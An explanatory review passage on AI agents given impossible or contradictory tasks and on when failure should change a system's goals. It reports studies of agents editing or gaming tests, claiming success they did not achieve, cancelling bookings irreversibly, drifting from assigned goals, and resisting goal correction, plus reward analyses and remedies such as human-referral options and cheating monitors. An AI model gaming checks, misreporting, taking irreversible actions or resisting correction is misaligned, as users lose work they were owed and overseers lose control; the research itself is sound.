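The last response is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to repair the damage. The order of an agent's actions can matter as much as its final report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and an honest message at that point does not restore the reservation.

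### What each study counts as correct

An agent could behave identically in several of these experiments and pass some but fail others.

| Study | Why the task is impossible | What counts as correct | Solvable tasks for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A required tool is missing | Saying that the task cannot be done | Yes |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | No sequence of actions works | Declaring it unsolvable | Yes |
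| Shayegani and colleagues | The request is contradictory or out of reach | Not pursuing it blindly | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | The tests contradict the description | Not passing the tests | Yes |
| Zhang | The tests contradict the description | Not editing the tests | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Varies, and some tasks are only unclear or risky | Refusing or asking before acting | Yes, as matched pairs |

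Suppose an agent uses its whole budget on honest attempts, fails and never mentions that the task is impossible. It gets a perfect score on *ImpossibleBench*, which measures how often agents replace the task, but no credit from Cheng and colleagues, who measure wasted persistence. An agent that asks a sensible question does well on Liu and colleagues' test, but in the planning puzzles it has no one to ask. GPT-5.5's 23.5% and GPT-5's 54% therefore measure different faults, and the gap between them is little evidence about progress from one model to the next.

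### Why agents carry on

A common explanation is that developers train agents on tasks where only completion earns a reward. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, argue that scoring completion alone builds a bias toward compliance. Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for any result that passes the check, c points for stopping on an infeasible task, and nothing otherwise. At the moment of decision:

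```
expected reward for stopping    =  c × P(task is infeasible)
expected reward for continuing  =  P(real success) + P(wrong result passes the check)
```

Suppose a task has a 70% chance of being infeasible, and an agent that continues has a 20% chance of real success and a 5% chance of getting a wrong result past the check. Either outcome earns one point, so continuing is worth 0.25 points on average. If stopping earns c points when the task is infeasible, it is worth 0.7c on average. When c is zero, stopping is worth nothing, so the agent should continue however hopeless the task looks. Stopping is the better choice once c exceeds about 0.36.

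The formula also shows why training might encourage an agent to alter the check. In the earlier locked-room example, every policy earned zero, so none was better than another. If the robot can edit the delivery record and the reward depends on that record, editing it earns a point while honest attempts still earn nothing.

But rewarding stops too generously trains agents to quit every task. If 40% of the training tasks are infeasible and c, the reward for stopping on one of them, is 1, an agent that refuses everything earns an average of 0.4 points per task. An agent that attempts everything and completes half of the feasible tasks earns 0.3. Designers would have to penalize unjustified stops or keep infeasible tasks rare enough that always quitting scores lower than trying.

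None of these six studies trained the same model with different rewards, so they do not test this explanation. Comparisons between existing models give only indirect evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models were better at stopping, but the largest Llama 3.1 model was worse at it than a smaller one. They infer that training choices matter more than size, though the two families differ in many other ways.

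Greater ability does not seem to bring better judgment about stopping. For each model, Liu and colleagues compared success on a solvable task with restraint on the impossible version of that task. The correlation averaged −0.10, so a model that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back when the task was made impossible.

Zhong and colleagues tested other possible causes more directly. They let agents submit several solutions and told them which tests had failed. Averaged over models, the cheating rate on contradictory software tasks was 38%, up from 33% when agents had a single submission. Repeated failure can therefore lead agents to replace the task, though the effect was modest. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, which is evidence against the idea that they cheat mainly when the work is hard.

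Extended reasoning had mixed effects when Cheng and colleagues switched it on and off in three Qwen3.5 models. With reasoning, the two smaller models carried on with infeasible tasks about 15 percentage points less often, but the largest carried on slightly more often, 44.7% of the time instead of 40.0%. With reasoning, the largest model tended to make suggestions, such as outside services the user could try, whereas without it the model simply said that it lacked the tool. A user might prefer the suggestions, so part of this difference comes from how strictly the researchers defined stopping.

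Failure to notice the problem explains only some cases. Liu and colleagues found that when agents had to discover the obstacle while working, in 74% of the failures the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the obstacle but did not act on it.

### Remedies and their cost on solvable tasks

Several remedies make agents persist or cheat less on impossible tasks. Their value also depends on how often they make agents give up on or fail tasks that the agents could have completed.

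| Remedy | Effect on impossible tasks | Effect on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop at flawed tests (short programming problems) | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% | No significant loss |
| Option to refer the task to a human (software projects) | GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12% | Relatively small loss |
| Hiding the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero | Performance fell |
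| Letting agents read the tests but not edit them | Cheating fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Performance stayed close to normal |
| One submission instead of several | Average cheating fell from 38% to 33% | Success fell from 83% to 80% |
| Prompt to reflect before each step (desktop tasks) | Claude Opus 4's blind pursuit fell from 63.3% to 21.1% | Not measured |
| Separate model that plans before another acts | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of carrying on fell from 54.6% to 17.5% with GPT-5.5 as planner | Not measured |

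Zhong and colleagues measured the first five. The wording of the instructions made a huge difference on short problems but much less in large software projects, where strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for help worked much better in those projects. An agent that found an error in the task could send a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once, so it no longer had to choose between failing again and getting around the tests. This option is useful only if the model takes it, and it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

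Making tests read-only blocks the simplest form of replacement, but the agent can still write code that satisfies a wrong test. Hiding the tests makes this much harder, but it also removes feedback that honest agents need. Zhong and colleagues also had language models check the records of finished runs for cheating. These models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems, but only 42% to 65% in large projects.

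The reflection prompt comes from Shayegani and colleagues, who report its effect over all 90 of their desktop tasks, not just the infeasible ones. Every task called for some restraint, so an agent that became too cautious to do anything would have appeared to improve.

The separate planner has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on infeasible tasks. They calculated the pairs' combined scores using the second model's success rate when it worked alone, which assumes that the planner never blocks a solvable task. The figure in the table also compares DeepSeek alone with a team that includes GPT-5.5, which was already much better at stopping.

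Other pairs give stronger evidence that planning first helps. With a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model as planner and GPT-OSS-120B carrying out the plan, the rate of carrying on fell to 2.6%, compared with 57.8% and 24.3% when each worked alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the abilities a task requires before work starts, which exposes a missing tool early. Alternatively, the planner may object too readily. Only a run on the solvable tasks would show which explanation is right.

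## Should failure ever change what a system ultimately wants?

A robot that marks a parcel as delivered because it couldn't reach room 12 has replaced the clerk's goal with an easier one. Designers could try to prevent this by letting failure change a system's beliefs, methods and subgoals, but never its final goal. Such a robot could conclude that room 12 is locked, look for another way in and deliver other parcels in the meantime. It would still count a parcel in room 12 as a success, so it would deliver the parcel if somebody unlocked the door.

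### Wanting a means only for its end

Yudkowsky proposed such a design in 2001 and called it a causal goal system. In this design, a subgoal is desirable only as long as the system predicts that it will lead to the final goal. His machine with the flashing monitor worked this way.

He also imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but the Dexters believe driving on the right prevents them, and the Sinisters believe driving on the left does. An ideal traffic controller would choose whichever side led to fewer accidents. If it found it had chosen wrongly, it would switch sides without changing its values.

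In an associative goal system, things that have accompanied success, and so predict reward, become rewarding themselves. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes human motivation this way. People learn to pursue money through this process, and perhaps some come to collect stamps through it too.

Suppose the delivery robot values taking the lift at 0.8 because 80% of its lift rides have led to a delivery. Then somebody walls up the lift's exit on the third floor. A causal robot that learns of this lowers the value to 0 at once. An associative robot that uses the temporal-difference rule, with α at 0.1, still values the lift at 0.47 after five failed trips and needs 20 failed trips to bring the value below 0.1. If riding the lift has become rewarding in itself, the value may never reach 0.

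Holding on to a subgoal can also damage the goals above it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can save most of the holiday by changing route or booking a later flight. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday, and one who insists on travelling in extreme weather may get hurt.

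### Why an agent might protect its final goal

Omohundro (2008) and later Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals. Omohundro called goal preservation a basic drive of any sufficiently intelligent system. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

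An agent in their model has a utility function, which scores every situation from 0 to 1. Each time it acts, it can also replace that function. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing such a change:

```
hedonistic:  E_same    [ Σ γ^(k−t) u_k+1(history up to k) ]
ignorant:    E_same    [ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(history up to k) ]
realistic:   E_changed [ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(history up to k) ]
```

In this notation, t is the present, k runs over present and future times, u_t is the present utility function, and γ makes later scores count for less. E_same is the average result if the agent's changes to itself don't affect how it acts, while E_changed includes the effect of those changes. A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent predicts that a new goal would make it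 act differently.

Suppose the delivery robot scores 1 for each day it delivers its parcel, has a 60% chance of doing so each day, and uses a γ of 0.9. It could replace this goal with a function that gives 1 every day, whatever happens. It would then make today's delivery run and stay at the charging station from tomorrow.

| Robot | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
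|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps the goal |

Failure gives the hedonistic robot more reason to replace its goal. If its daily chance of a delivery fell to 10%, keeping the goal would be worth only 1, while replacing it would still be worth 10. The realistic robot would still keep the goal, because replacing it would be worth only 0.1.

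Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself, under these conditions:

- The agent's initial policy is the best one by the realistic formula.
- The agent knows what each change to itself would do.
- Its utility function and its predictions about the world do not depend on which changes it has made to itself.
- Nobody else changes its utility function.

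The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches by following its policy, and it does not cover the evidence the agent receives. A chess program of this kind would not rewrite its goal to "always satisfied", but it might alter the software that reports who won, as the delivery robot might alter its record.

The proof also allows any change that is no worse by the present utility function. If the robot were certain that nothing it did could ever help get a parcel into room 12, keeping the goal and dropping it would be equally good. The robot would then have no reason to protect the goal, though even a small chance of making a difference would give it one.

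This protection has a serious drawback. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function and tried to correct it, a realistic agent would resist. The agent needs some way to accept corrections from the right people without letting anyone else change its goals.

### Who can change a child's goals?

In *Attachments and Goals*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) suggests how children might do this. A child named Carol is pretending to bake a cake out of mud. She tries to fill a cup with a fork, but the mud slips through, so she uses a spoon instead. Minsky then imagines what she would learn if other people praised or scolded her.

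| What happens | What Carol learns |
|---|---|
| The fork fails | Not to use a fork for this |
| The spoon works | To use a spoon for this |
| A stranger scolds her | To avoid the place where it happened |
| Her mother scolds her | That playing with mud is a bad goal |
| Her mother praises her | That playing with mud is a good goal |

In Minsky's example, a child named Carol changes her method when she fails with a fork, but becomes ashamed of her goal when her mother reproaches her. Minsky argues that trial and error can connect new subgoals to goals a child already has, but can't explain where new high-level goals come from. He thinks children acquire these through the pride and shame they feel in front of people they are attached to, whom he calls "imprimers". An older child may imagine how an imprimer would react even when that person is far away.

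Minsky limits the power to change a child's high-level goals to imprimers, because a stranger who had it could make the child do anything. He expects evolution to have favoured children with a defence against this, since those without one would have been less likely to survive. The defence need not be perfect. An imaginary student in the chapter objects that compliments work even from people he doesn't respect, and Minsky replies that attachment would be only one of several ways people learn goals.

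He offers this as conjecture and says he knows of no research that has found the brain machinery involved. There is also a simpler explanation: Carol may like mud as much as ever but want her mother's approval more, and have learned only that playing with mud gets in the way of that other goal. It would help to know whether she still avoided mud when she was sure her mother would never find out.

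### When means acquire a value of their own

A rule that protects final goals but lets subgoals change works only if the system can tell the two apart. An agent written in GOAL has a separate list of goals, but a neural network may not, so changing its weights after a failure could alter both its methods and its final goal.

When a system comes to value new things for their own sake, Herd and colleagues call it motivation drift. The obvious remedy is to fix the final goal and check each action against it anew. They credit this approach to Yudkowsky and others, but argue that it creates a different problem, representation drift, in which a system may interpret the same goal differently as it learns. A person who decides that cows count as pets will start to protect cows without having adopted a new principle. Similarly, an agent told to make people happy might begin in conventional ways and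 later decide that forcing heroin on them would achieve the goal better.

Values that have spread by association may partly protect against this. Herd and colleagues discuss a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it and then loses their faith. In a purely causal system, helping the poor would lose its value as soon as the belief was lost, unless it served some other final goal. Many people keep helping, and Herd and colleagues say this is because helping has become valuable in itself. The same process that makes some people collect stamps can also preserve decent behaviour after the original reason for it is gone.

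Association also has the advantage of needing less computation. A system that has stored the value of riding the lift can look it up, whereas a causal system has to predict what the ride would lead to. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which stored values guide the system's lines of thought, but before it acts, and especially before it changes its own goals, it must fully predict the outcome and judge it by its present goals. They argue for these conclusions without testing any of the designs, and find none that avoids every kind of goal change.

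### Correcting the stated goal

A system that never revises its final goal will keep a mistaken one. If the clerk types "21" instead of "12", a robot whose final goal is the typed instruction will keep acting on the error. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by treating a designer's written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot can then correct its interpretation of the stated goal while continuing to pursue the intended one.

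Their main assumption is that designers choose a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. They express it as a probability:

```
P(stated reward | intended reward)  ∝  exp( β × V )
```

V is how much of the intended reward the robot would get, on average, if it followed the stated reward in the designer's training environment. β is larger for a more skilful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated reward which rewards the designer may have intended.

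Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot 10 points for a delivery and subtracts 1 point per minute, after testing this reward in a building without stairs. In a new building, the robot can take a three-minute route past an open stairwell or a six-minute route around it. Before reading the stated reward, it assigns a 10% probability to the designer wanting to subtract 20 points for driving near a stairwell. That penalty would have made no difference in the old building, so the stated reward is no evidence against it, and the probability stays at 10%.

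| How the robot scores the routes | Past the stairwell | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reward, taken literally | 7 | 4 |
| Average over what the designer may have meant | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case | −13 | 4 |

The robot goes around the stairwell only when it plans for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this cautious planning because an average doesn't reflect how uncertain the robot is.

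"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer had seen only dirt, grass and target cells, but the new maps also contained 5% lava. Robots that took the stated reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that considered what else the designer might have intended mostly avoided it. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when the reward depended on a program that sorted each cell into a known type of terrain, partly because that program could misclassify lava as the target.

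A worst-case planner avoids pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will also need to ask their designers questions. The robot must also include the true intention, or something close to it, among the possibilities it considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise requires the robot to start with probabilities for the possible intentions. The Lavaland model also treats designers' mistakes as random, though people may make the same mistake repeatedly.

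The robots in these experiments became cautious before anything had gone wrong. Such a robot would learn little about whether the clerk meant room 12 from failing to open that room's door, but it would learn a great deal if the clerk complained after a successful delivery to room 21.

This approach may also make an agent less likely to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. If its utility function is "do what the designer intended" from the start, a correction changes only its beliefs, so it has a reason to listen. Yudkowsky similarly wanted an AI that would heed its programmers' intentions even if they had all described the right action wrongly. But the agent also needs a definition of "intention", and that could be mistaken too. Herd and colleagues doubt that "do what I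 mean" is much easier to interpret reliably than "maximize human preferences".

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book about people who stop wanting what they cannot have. He called this adaptive preference formation. The fox stops jumping, but it also lowers its opinion of the grapes, although the height of the vine is no evidence of how they taste.

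Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. Someone who has lived in a city and disliked it has learned from experience, and will probably still prefer the country when city rents fall. But a person who dismissed the city only because they could not afford it may want to move there as soon as they can.

Whether a change of goal is a loss depends partly on whether we judge it by the old goal or the new one. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that would give its owner constant joy but make every other goal seem unimportant. People should accept the device if they judge it by their future joy, but refuse it if they judge it by what they want now. The fox resembles the hedonistic robot because both end up satisfied by changing what satisfies them.

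If a goal is permanently out of reach, a person who stops wanting it loses no chance of reaching it, and the change may relieve the distress that people with "frozen" goals reported. But if the obstacle might go away, someone who has stopped wanting the goal may miss the chance to reach it. The change can also hide an injustice. A girl who is barred from school and stops wanting an education may say she is content, but that does not show she has been treated fairly. Elster used this kind of case to question whether satisfied wants are a good measure of a just society.

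The delivery robot's case is simpler because it acts for somebody else. If it dropped the goal of delivering to room 12 because the door was locked, the clerk would still want the parcel there. The change would leave the clerk worse off, even if the robot scored itself as fully successful.

### Measuring goal drift in language-model agents

Goal drift is a gradual, unauthorised change in the goal that a system pursues. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares served one goal or the other, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. Its drift score was:

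```
drift  =  share of budget in goal-aligned stocks without pressure
          −  share of budget in goal-aligned stocks during the test
```

An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% during the test would score 0.2. A negative result counted as 0.

In one experiment, agents were told to either maximise profits or minimise emissions, and they received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. All four models drifted from their assigned goal. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

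In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions, and then return to reducing emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the profitable but polluting ones it already held. In general, agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

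Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, and almost all the drift under pressure disappeared. However, it often returned when a model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed for 30 rounds while drifting. The next table also shows the results of a test that switched the instructions halfway through from maximising profits to minimising emissions.

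| Model | Pressure alone | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | When the instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Almost no drift | Drifted further | Adopted the new goal |
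| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Drifted further | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal. An agent can stick to a goal under pressure and still fail its users by ignoring an authorised change. Models that obeyed the main instructions did not reliably resist drift, either. When a user's message contradicted those instructions, the Gemini models usually followed the user.

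*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on programming work. Each run had 12 tasks and one rule, such as favouring speed over an extra security check. The code included comments with arguments against the rule, much like the stranger's arguments against Carol's goal. GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security instead, it rarely drifted towards speed. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes gave up a privacy rule when the comments included arguments for more useful data.

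A high drift score shows only that an agent departed from its instructions, not that its new behaviour is worse. Menon and colleagues also had agents run the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. An agent that moved the sickest patients to the front had drifted by their measure, though many people would prefer what it did. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that there is still no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

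### Did failure cause the drift?

These experiments don't show that failure caused the drift. Arike and colleagues told agents that the fund was struggling, but they mixed this news with investors' complaints, distracting questions and, once an agent had drifted, praise. The bad news was also about poor returns, so it gave agents told to reduce emissions no evidence that they were failing at that goal. The researchers wrote the messages in advance, so an agent could read that its fund was struggling however well it had done.

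In the experiment with a temporary goal, the agent drifted after meeting its profit target, failing to go back to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues suspected that it was copying its own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced its past responses with random text, and agents given more of this text did worse afterwards. A long stretch of repeated filler in a single message, which added length without examples to copy, had much less effect. They call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations supporting it were not statistically significant. Copying would also fit the case of the agents that drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini, since they had a long record of bad examples to copy.

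Some of the measured drift may come from faults in the attempt or the instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal much more consistently once Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Some coding agents broke a rule even without hostile comments, but a language model that read the records found no sign that they had planned to break it. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been unable to follow the rule reliably.

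Drift can also come before failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied agents that departed from the usual sequence of tool calls for a task. One departure made another more likely, and this effect was stronger in runs that eventually failed. These departures were changes in method rather than in goals, but they show why finding drift and failure in the same run does not establish which caused the other.

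Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of failure when they found that agents cheated somewhat more if allowed several submissions. But the extra submissions gave the agents more chances to cheat, and they may have been trying to pass the tests from the start. To find out whether failure changes an agent's goal, researchers could give two groups of agents the same instructions and messages but let only one group's attempts succeed. They could then give both groups a new task where the original goal is easy to reach, and see whether the agents that had failed still pursue it.
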